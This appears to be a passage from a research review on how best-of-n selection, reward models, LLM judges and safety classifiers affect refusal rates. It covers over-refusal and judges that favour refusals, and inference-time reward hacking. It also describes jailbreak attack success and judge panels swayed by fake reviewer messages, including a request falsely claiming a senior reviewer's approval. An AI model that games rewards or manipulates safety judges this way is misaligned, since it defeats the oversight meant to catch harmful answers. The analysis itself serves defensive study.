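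In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them to pick the best of n answers, and scored the picks with the large model. As n grew, the picks' scores from the small model kept rising, but their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

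The large model's score fitted the curve d × (α − β × d), where d measures how far selection has moved the system from the original model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then checked it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

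Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, about half of a winner's apparent advantage is real, so selection still improves the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had some other pattern. One possibility is that a reward model makes its worst mistakes on unusual answers, which are more likely to appear among the samples when n is large.

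Over-optimisation can start well below 1,000 candidates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates. In those tests, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human raters disagree.

More preference data delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable score rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well,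 so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, only the comparisons relevant to a prompt count towards the limit. If few of the comparisons involve refusals, over-optimisation might begin at a smaller n on dangerous prompts than on ordinary ones. They did not test this, and averaged the judge's scores over 128 varied prompts.

### How far selection moves the system

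Gao and colleagues' d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a system has drifted from the original model. For each answer the new system returns, its probability under the new system is divided by its probability under the original model. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, so it is 0 if nothing has changed.

Many papers calculated the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for four candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper limit. It is close to the true value when every individual answer is improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large. It can be far too high when there are few possible answers. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model always scores the same one higher,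 the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes.

That two-output case resembles a choice between refusing and complying at a refusal rate of r = 0.5, and it shows that a small divergence can still allow a large change in refusals. Removing every refusal from a prompt, while leaving the relative frequency of the compliant answers unchanged, produces a divergence of −log(1 − r). That is 2.30 at r = 0.9 but only 0.11 at r = 0.1, so a cap on divergence protects refusals least where they are rarest. A cap of 0.2 would prevent the complete loss of refusals at r = 0.9 but permit it at r = 0.1.

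Averaging weakens the cap further. If 5% of the prompts in a test set had r = 0.9 and the system stopped refusing them entirely, while nothing else changed, the average divergence would be about 0.12. The system would pass the same cap even though it now answered every prompt in the group it used to refuse most.

### Whether the good answers are there to find

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. They found that this depends on coverage, which is how much probability the original model already gives to the answers an ideal system would return. To measure coverage, they divide each answer's probability under the ideal system by its probability under the original model, then average this ratio over the ideal system's answers. A lower average means better coverage.

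Suppose the model refuses a dangerous prompt with probability r, and the ideal response is to refuse in the same words the model already uses. The ideal system makes each of those refusals 1/r times as probable, so the coverage number is 1.1 at r = 0.9 and 20 at r = 0.05. The second case is difficult partly because refusals are rare, so five samples would contain at least one only 23% of the time.

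Drawing more samples solves the scarcity but gives the reward model's errors more chances to affect which response is selected. Huang and colleagues proved that every selection method has a worst case in which the result falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ × √C × ε, where C is the coverage number and ε is the reward model's typical error. With C = 20 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.11, however many samples the system draws.

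They also proved that best-of-n can match the best possible result if the developer chooses n well and the ratio is limited for every answer, not only on average. Without that strict coverage condition, it can fall short, and in either case it gets worse once n passes a critical value. In their experiments on school mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell in the same way as n increased. The refusal example meets the strict condition because every ratio is the same. Choosing n is still hard because the right value depends on r and on the reward model's errors, which both differ between prompts.

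### Choosing by weighted chance

One way to limit the drift is to stop always taking the winner. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, analysed a rule that picks a candidate at random, with weights that depend on the scores. A candidate with score s gets the weight exp(s/λ). A λ close to 0 gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ makes all candidates equally likely. (The paper calls λ a temperature, but it is separate from the temperature used to sample the tokens.)

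Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule, InferenceTimePessimism. In the simplified form that Hsu and colleagues give, each answer's weight is proportional to its score, so an extremely high score raises the weight much less than it would under an exponential rule. The table applies these rules to the five answers to the pyrotechnic question. The two refusals had invented scores of 0.2 and 0.7, and the three compliant answers had 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

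| Rule | Chance of a refusal | Chance of the most detailed compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-n | 0% | 100% |
| Soft, λ = 0.1 | 11% | 83% |
| Soft, λ = 0.5 | 31% | 34% |
| Weights proportional to scores | 31% | 31% |
| Random choice | 40% | 20% |

The softer rules bring back some refusals by moving the system towards its original behaviour. If the reward model generally scores refusals lower, these rules can't make refusals more common than in the original samples.

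Verdun and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the results of soft selection approach a fixed distribution, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by its weight and then rescaled. For a given λ, the gap from that distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the overlapping example, where ordinary best-of-n eventually removes every refusal, the refusal rate settles at 62% if λ is 1, 50% if λ is 0.5 and 1.8% if λ is 0.25. Soft selection therefore limits drift, but a developer who chooses a small λ can still lose almost all the refusals.

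Hsu and colleagues argue that no single setting suits every prompt. When many answers score close to the maximum, their theory favours the cautious rule, because the reward model's errors are then more likely to determine which answer is selected. When high scores are rare, it favours the exponential weights, which are better at picking out the few outstanding answers. Their method uses the top scores for each prompt to estimate how common high scores are, and moves between the two rules accordingly.

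On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 candidates, ordinary and soft best-of-n typically lost accuracy as n became large. The cautious rule stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak accuracy than the cautious rule and did not lose accuracy as n became large.

Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates and can go wrong when the scores form several clusters. Many systems probably draw fewer than 50. A prompt that draws both refusals and compliant answers could easily produce two clusters, so the method may be least reliable on the prompts where selection determines whether the system refuses.

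*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the amount of selection that maximizes the true reward. To protect refusals, a developer would need a measure of true reward that decreases when a refusal is lost.

### Penalising unusual answers

Regularised best-of-n subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score, then returns the candidate with the highest result. Ichihara and colleagues compare several penalties, including a KL penalty that is larger for candidates that are less probable under the original model. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers nearly always have lower probabilities than short ones. The KL penalty would therefore tend to favour a short stock refusal over three pages of instructions.

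Another version penalizes a candidate for differing from the rest of the set. The penalty is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the candidate and every candidate in the set, including itself, so it works like a similarity vote added to the reward score. In the earlier example of two near-identical refusals and three more varied compliant answers, the penalty is 0.55 for each refusal and 0.56 for each compliant answer, so the choice would probably depend on the reward scores. If the compliant answers had a similarity of 0.8 to one another, their penalty would fall to 0.44, which would give them an advantage.

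Ichihara and colleagues show that a randomised version of the KL method is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward when an opponent can alter the scores within set limits. This helps explain why such penalties guard against a faulty reward model. The penalties still aren't guaranteed to preserve refusals, because the result also depends on the scores and on what the original model usually does.

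Pessimistic best-of-n instead tries to detect answers that the reward model can't score reliably. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so the system lowers the answer's score in proportion to the error, a method they call caution.

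They tested it on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, with up to 512 candidates per question. The network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
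|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced the losses at large n. On the two harder sets, it worked best without the reward score, which suggests that the score was making selection worse there. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and adding caution moved it to 996th. A short, correct solution to another problem rose from 976th to first.

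The effect of caution on refusals depends on which answers are typical in the network's training data. A network trained on answers to school mathematics probably had very few refusals in its data, so it might penalise them as unusual. If it were trained on answers to dangerous prompts that the model mostly refuses, it might penalise compliance instead. Caution would then favour the model's usual behaviour, as a vote does, and could remove refusals where they are in the minority.

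Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety, but they tested only reasoning. The other work on over-optimisation and its remedies did not measure refusals either. Gao, Aouad, Ichihara and their colleagues judged the selected answers by reward scores, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks such as school mathematics, and Hsu and colleagues used accuracy and a second reward model. The rise and fall in quality is well established for these measures, but these studies do not show whether refusals rise, fall or change direction as n grows.

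### Judging best-of-n by its win rate

The case against ordinary best-of-n is weaker when success is measured by win rate instead of average true reward, which Huang and colleagues used. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the system's answer beats one from the original model, with ties counting as half. Sriraman and Block (2026) used it in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that it is more realistic for open-ended answers because people usually compare two answers rather than give either a meaningful numerical reward.

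Sriraman and Block also measured the reward model's errors differently, as the share of pairs of typical answers that it ranks in the wrong order. They proved that, under these assumptions, ordinary best-of-n is as good as any method if the developer chooses n well. InferenceTimePessimism can be much worse. Best-of-n still suffers from reward hacking when n is too large, so they proposed a variant that limits how heavily the system can favour improbable answers. They proved that this variant performs equally well and doesn't get worse as n grows.

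A high win rate according to the reward model doesn't guarantee one according to people. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons with a single sample, which is 98.5% for 64 candidates. Nakano and colleagues' human raters preferred the best of 64 only 68% of the time. Disagreement among raters may explain some of that gap, but poor ranking by the reward model could explain much of it.

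The win rate also doesn't measure how much worse a losing answer is. A loss due to a clumsy sentence counts the same as a loss due to instructions for making a toxin. A system could replace a few refusals with dangerous answers and still have a high win rate if it improved enough of its other answers.

Measuring errors on typical pairs has a similar weakness. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous prompt 99% of the time. If two of its answers are drawn at random, there is only a 2% chance that one refuses and the other complies. A reward model could prefer the compliant answer in every such pair and still rank 98% of all pairs correctly. With that reward model, best-of-16 would comply 14.9% of the time and best-of-64 would comply 47.4% of the time, compared with 1% for a single sample. Sriraman and Block's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when n is well chosen, and the best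 choice for this prompt is a single sample.

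## What reward models and LLM judges prefer

The effect of best-of-n on refusals depends on what the reward model or judge prefers. Researchers usually measure this by comparing its scores for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt. The refusal should score higher if the prompt is harmful and lower if it is harmless. A test needs both kinds of prompt, because a reward model that always preferred refusals would get every harmful prompt right.

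### Paired tests of reward models

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the best-known early test of reward models. Its safety section has 490 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about "killing" a computer process. The table shows how often six of the reward models scored the right response higher than the wrong one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

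| Reward model | Dangerous requests: refusal wins | XSTest unsafe prompts: refusal wins | XSTest safe prompts: answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 93.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Starling-RM 34B | 84.0% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 93.0% | 91.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 93.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM 13B | 18.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 25.0% | 51.3% | 92.4% |

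ArmoRM and Starling did fairly well on both kinds of prompt. UltraRM and Zephyr leaned towards compliance, which Lambert and colleagues attributed to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. If a system sampled one refusal and one dangerous answer like those in the test, UltraRM would pick the dangerous one 82% of the time. Qwen had the opposite problem and preferred the refusal on 58% of the harmless prompts.

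Qwen, StableLM and Zephyr are chat models, not purpose-built reward models. Their developers trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Each model's score for an answer measures how much this training raised the answer's probability.

### Length and formatting can change the winner

Refusals are usually shorter than the answers they are compared with. To test whether this matters, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) prepared every response in *RM-Bench* in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and bullet points. The short safety responses averaged under 30 tokens and the formatted ones about 400. The test used 284 harmful prompts and 157 harmless ones.

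The next two tables show results for six of the 36 reward models. On harmful prompts, the refusal should win.

| Reward model | Harmful answer is more elaborate | Same style | Refusal is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron 340B Reward | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, mixed preferences | 94% | 69% | 32% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B DPO, Nectar data | 39% | 85% | 97% |
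| Tulu 2.5 13B DPO, Chatbot Arena data | 10% | 30% | 64% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B DPO, HH data | 98% | 96% | 90% |

On harmless prompts, the helpful answer should win.

| Reward model | Refusal is more elaborate | Same style | Helpful answer is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Nemotron 340B Reward | 66% | 81% | 86% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, mixed preferences | 78% | 88% | 88% |
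| Tulu 2.5 13B DPO, Nectar data | 33% | 90% | 98% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B DPO, Chatbot Arena data | 77% | 94% | 99% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B DPO, HH data | 67% | 59% | 50% |

The Skywork model was accurate in every column. The Nectar model preferred refusals of harmful requests when the styles matched, but usually preferred the harmful answer when it was more elaborate. That is probably the most common case in best-of-n, where a one-line apology is compared with pages of instructions. On harmful prompts, the mixed-preference Tulu model tended to favor the simpler answer. A short refusal nearly always beat a more elaborate harmful answer, but an elaborate refusal beat a shorter harmful answer only 32% of the time, so a refusal with an explanation could do worse than a flat one.

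The last three models have the same size and training method but learned from different preferences. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two models' answers, and the model trained on its data usually preferred harmful answers over refusals. The model trained on HH, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, nearly always preferred refusals on harmful prompts but did little better than chance on harmless ones. The preferences a reward model learns from can therefore determine whether selecting answers with it removes refusals or adds them.

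A reward model that accurately ranks pairs may still fail to rank a refusal first in a larger set. Suppose the Skywork model scores one refusal and 15 compliant answers, and the refusal has a 97.2% chance of outscoring any one of them. If that chance were the same on every prompt and the comparisons were independent, the refusal would outscore all 15 only 65% of the time. If the losses all fell on the same 2.8% of prompts, it would do so 97.2% of the time. The true figure would lie between these two, depending on the upper tail of the scores.

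The pairs also differ from the candidates in a real system. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the refusals of harmful prompts, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers. A reward model might score one model's style higher, which it could not do when all the candidates come from the same model.

### What newer benchmarks measure

The models in these tables date from 2024 or earlier, and newer benchmarks are less informative about refusals. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) released *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. The version published at a 2026 conference as *RewardEval* reports that models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Each safety prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, which is closer to best-of-n than a single pair is. But the benchmark's single safety score does not separate a preference for harmful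 compliance from a preference for over-refusal.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six items in the safety set. One prompt asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The response labeled correct refuses on copyright grounds, and one of those labeled incorrect is a short fan-fiction outline, so a reward model is scored as right on this item when it prefers an over-refusal.

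*RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on varied user preferences, drops any safety item where a response contains a standard refusal phrase, so its safety scores do not measure how a reward model ranks refusals.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) studied a kind of non-answer related to refusal. It tested whether reward models prefer "I can't tell from these documents" when the documents don't contain the answer. Many preferred an attempted answer, even though they also tended to favour shorter responses. Most of the open models and specialist reward models were only slightly better than chance across the whole test. Training on suitable comparisons improved the results, so the preference for attempting an answer is not fixed.

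Developers sometimes correct for refusals separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewarded responses to harmless prompts with the average of a newer Skywork reward model's score and a score from GPT-5 mini, which judged whether the response was a refusal. This works in training because the developer already knows which prompts are harmless, but a deployed selector has to work that out for each request.

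### How users and scorers rank partial compliance

Paired tests leave out the responses between a flat refusal and full help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five strategies: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a related topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Their partially compliant responses contained no notice that anything was missing.

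The researchers collected 3,840 ratings of query-response pairs from 480 people in the United States. Each query was neutral, such as "How do vaccines work?", and came with a motive assigned to the participant, such as completing a medical school assignment or writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance. The table shows how far each strategy's ratings differed from those for full compliance on a seven-point scale.

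| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.62 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.36 | +2.85 |

Users ranked full compliance first, partial compliance second and flat refusals last. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, and their order depended on the question. The overall order also held when the motive was malicious, but partial compliance then scored 2.08 points below full compliance on helpfulness, compared with 0.76 points below when the motive was benign.

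These ratings measure how people feel about a response, not whether it is safe. The participants with malicious motives were playing a role, and the researchers had checked that no response contained harmful content, so participants who preferred full compliance were not choosing dangerous instructions.

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five strategies. Two of the reward models were from Skywork, two were QRM models and one was the mixed-preference Tulu model. They used their own 45 neutral queries and a set of 440 that looked harmful but could be harmless in context. They ran each set of queries with no stated motive, with a benign motive and with a malicious motive.

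For neutral queries, most reward models changed their rankings with the motive. Full and partial compliance did best when the motive was benign, while flat and explained refusals did best when it was malicious. For queries that looked harmful, QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, and the others ranked it lower. Tulu's result fits its weak performance on style-matched harmful prompts in RM-Bench.

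Scorers often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four alternatives to full compliance, and several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was malicious. Users ranked them in nearly the reverse order. Partial compliance did well on neutral queries with benign motives, so the claim that it did poorly in all conditions presumably has exceptions. Where that claim holds, best-of-n would tend to replace partial compliance with a flat refusal or full help, depending on the scorer.

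These results may not carry over to deployed selectors, which usually receive a request without a reliable statement of why the user wants an answer. A reward model that ranks responses well when given the motive could still choose badly without it.

### Judges are less hostile to refusals than users

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared users' votes with two LLM judges' verdicts on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. A trained classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or policy, from technical refusals, such as "I don't have access to real-time data". The classifier matched human labels 88% of the time. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, losses and ties.

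| Answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal or disclaimer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged as when users did. Part of the difference arose because GPT-4o's judgments included fewer ties, which also raised the win rates of ordinary answers. Pasch therefore estimated the effect of a refusal after adjusting for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of opposing answer. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

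Pasch calls the gap a moderation bias and suggests that safety training taught the judges to value ethical refusals. Neither judge was more lenient than users towards technical refusals, which supports that explanation, but the study did not examine the judges' training. It also does not establish whether the judges or the users were right, because the classifier recorded the reason a model gave for refusing, not whether the request was harmful. The ethical refusals therefore include an unknown number of over-refusals.

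Answers that helped but included an ethical disclaimer did much better than refusals. They won 38% of the users' votes and 46% of GPT-4o's verdicts, about the same as ordinary answers. A selector would therefore be unlikely to reject a harmful answer that came with a warning.

The users' votes also help explain why the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data favoured compliance. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on feedback in real conversations, tries to correct for this by having a language model check whether each refused request was harmful, so that a user's annoyance need not count against a justified refusal.

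### Judges can still favour compliance

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs of answers with four human annotators per pair. They selected pairs where the annotators disagreed, the prompt came from a collection meant to test harmlessness, and one answer complied while the other refused. The judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, with ties making up the rest.

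They found a stronger preference for compliance in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Among the 50 prompts that their own reward model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance in all 21. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the prompts because people were likely to disagree about them, so the result can't show how judges treat refusals in general.

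The judge also clearly preferred some kinds of refusal to others. Refusals that suggested a solution won 74% of the time against those that did not, and refusals that encouraged professional help won 77%. Refusals that clearly stated a complete inability to help won only 22%. The judge even preferred refusals that criticised the user's request or values, by 65% to 25%. When every candidate refuses, a judge like this would return a more elaborate refusal, which may still annoy the user.

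The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Pasch compared judges with users, while Zhang and colleagues compared compliance with refusal. A judge can favour compliance and still rate refusals higher than users do. In Pasch's data, too, GPT-4o ruled against ethical refusals more often than for them (50% to 31%).

The comparison sets also differ. Zhang and colleagues always compared a refusal with a compliant answer, whereas Pasch compared some refusals with other refusals. A comparison between two refusals adds one win and one loss unless it is a tie, which pulls the loss rate towards 50%. Excluding ties, refusals lost 79% of comparisons in MultiPref and 62% in Pasch's data with GPT-4o. If 40% of the refusals in MultiPref had been compared with another refusal, the MultiPref figure would have been about 67%. The 40% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the different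 pairings could account for much of the gap.

The choice of prompts probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which annotators disagreed, which excluded requests so dangerous that everyone preferred the refusal. Pasch included ordinary traffic of all kinds. The studies also gave their judges different instructions, and neither tested the other's. Directly comparing a refusal with a compliant answer is more relevant to best-of-n, and in that comparison judges favour compliance on disputed prompts.

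An LLM judge's verdict is a poor indicator of whether people disagree about how to answer a request. In MultiPref, the judge named a winner on 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they clearly agreed. Ordinary reward models gave similarly large score differences in both cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. It detected disagreement better but was still far from reliable.

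### Choosing among several candidates

A reward model applies the preferences it learned in training, but a developer can change an LLM judge's standards by rewriting its instructions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) used opposite rubrics for unsafe and safe test prompts. On unsafe prompts, the judge had to look for an "immediate, unambiguous refusal" and penalise any compliance. On safe prompts, it had to reward direct help and penalise unnecessary refusals.

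For the pyrotechnic question, the rubric for unsafe prompts would favour one of the two refusals, and the rubric for safe prompts would favour one of the three compliant answers. Someone therefore has to decide whether the request deserves a refusal before choosing a rubric. *Let Them Down Easy!* avoided that step by giving its GPT-4o judge a single rubric covering appropriateness, helpfulness and the balance between safety and usefulness, which left the judge to decide that balance.

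Even a judge that considers safety can give too much weight to the appearance of caution. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu request for ways to run a deepfake advertisement without the spokesperson's permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics. This is only one example, but such a judge might rank a harmful answer that includes a warning above a plain refusal.

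Three-way judgements are also less reliable than two-way ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed substantially more often about borderline responses when they could choose only safe or unsafe. A rubric that gives partial compliance its own rank may therefore produce less consistent selections.

The order of the candidates can also matter. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text. When it swapped the order of two answers, some judges changed their choice much more often than others. The judges were even more vulnerable to length, preferring longer answers that meant the same thing. In a survey of earlier work, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists both biases for LLM judges and notes that reward models also favour longer responses.

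The order of candidates could affect how often the system refuses. Suppose a hypothetical judge picks the first candidate 20% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise returns a compliant answer if there is one. With five candidates and r = 0.3, a judge without this position bias would return a refusal only 0.2% of the time. With the bias and a random order, the rate rises to 6.2%. If the software lists candidates in the order they finish, short refusals may come first. If they always did, the system would refuse 16.8% of the time. Shuffling the candidates removes the advantage of finishing early, but some selections are still arbitrary.

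An LLM judge may also refuse to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. Rewording the instructions could change whether a judge answered. The missing verdicts were not a random sample, so dropping them would distort the results.

In a best-of-n system, a judge that refuses to choose a response is likely to do so on prompts where safety matters. If the software treats the missing verdict as a formatting error and returns the first candidate, the refusal rate on those prompts returns to that of a single sample, provided the candidates are in random order. If it sends the candidates to a more permissive judge, that judge decides the dangerous cases. A developer could have the system return a refusal instead, but an overcautious judge would then make it refuse harmless requests.

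### Panels that share misleading context

Some systems replace the single judge with a panel that decides by majority vote. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested such a panel when every judge reads the same misleading message. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled items from six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading six lines attributed to other reviewers. These reviewers all abstained in the control condition and all gave the wrong label in the main test. The table shows how often harmless items were labelled "unsafe". The panel needed at least four of six votes to apply that label.

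| Condition | Average judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six reviewers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six reviewers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the third. Even when the models judged alone, the panel's false alarm rate was higher than the 8.6% that independent errors would have produced, because the same items tended to confuse several models. The false message made most judges so likely to say "unsafe" that a majority for that verdict was almost certain. One of the questions was how to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged alone and unsafe after they read the message.

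Judges switched to "unsafe" in 75.3% of the cases where the message urged it, but to "safe" in only 16.8% of the cases where it urged that. The share of harmful items the panel missed rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. In a system that refused whenever the panel objected, the judges' susceptibility to the message would mainly cause over-refusal.

A claim of authority was more dangerous. When a single "senior" reviewer called a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5 7B reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B reversed 75.8%. Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B reversed none, so the risk depends on which models are on the panel.

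Newer models were not consistently more resistant to false messages from peers. In a smaller test with about 40 harmless items per dataset, these messages changed 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts, depending on the dataset, and 12% to 58% of the later GPT-5.4 mini's. Telling Qwen2.5 7B to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts it had changed.

Hu and Qu wrote the reviewers' messages themselves, so the experiment did not involve a real discussion between judges. It also tested how judges label safety, not how they choose a candidate. But a judge that reads all the candidates in one prompt may see similar cues, because refusals often include a claim that the request is dangerous. A user could also write in the request that a senior reviewer has approved it. Hiding the judges' verdicts from one another would block such messages between judges, but it would not remove misleading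 claims from the request or the candidates.

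## Selecting and filtering with a safety model

Reward models and LLM judges score safety together with helpfulness, length and style. A safety model takes a request and an answer and estimates only how likely the answer is to be harmful. Some systems return the candidate with the lowest estimate. Others use the estimate to reject candidates before a reward model ranks the rest, or subtract it from the reward as a penalty. The safety model's mistakes affect all of these systems, and selection can make a mistake that is rare among the candidates common among the returned answers.

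### Returning the safest candidate

The simplest method is best-of-n with a safety score in place of the reward score. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared it with two kinds of tree search, which score an answer while the model is still writing it. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search can also test continuations before choosing one. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored them. The prompts were harmful requests from the HEx-PHI set, combined with a jailbreak that Llama 3's own training resists poorly.

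Here, best-of-n reduced attack success more than tree search did, although tree search does better on many reasoning problems. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations available, attack success was about 50% with best-of-n, about 70% with beam search and about 80% with Monte Carlo tree search.

The reason is the amount of computation that scoring takes. Best-of-n calls the safety model once for each finished answer, while tree search calls it at every step for every extension it considers, so even a small classifier adds a lot of computation. When the researchers let beam search consider four extensions at a time instead of two, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Qiu and colleagues add that tree search on reasoning problems can check answers against one another by voting, which open-ended requests don't allow.

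These comparisons used only a tenth of the dataset. The reported rates fit a sample of 32 prompts, so some differences are tiny. For example, looking two steps ahead in Monte Carlo tree search lowered attack success from 90.6% to 87.5%, which would be a difference of one prompt.

Qiu and colleagues' own method, SAFFRON-1, is a beam search with a scorer that needs less computation. The scorer is a model that estimates the safety of every possible next token in one call. The researchers trained it on 4 million scores that Llama Guard had given to partial conversations. The search avoids tokens that never appeared in the training data, because the model's estimates for them are arbitrary. It also stores the calculations for openings that several partial answers share.

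The table shows attack success on the full HEx-PHI set and on Ai2 Refusals, a set of 200 dangerous or offensive prompts. Every selection method had the same compute budget as best-of-n with 32 candidates.

| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-n | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

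A wider search lowered attack success further. On HEx-PHI, attacks on SAFFRON-1 succeeded 82.7% of the time when it kept one partial answer and 33.6% of the time when it kept 64.

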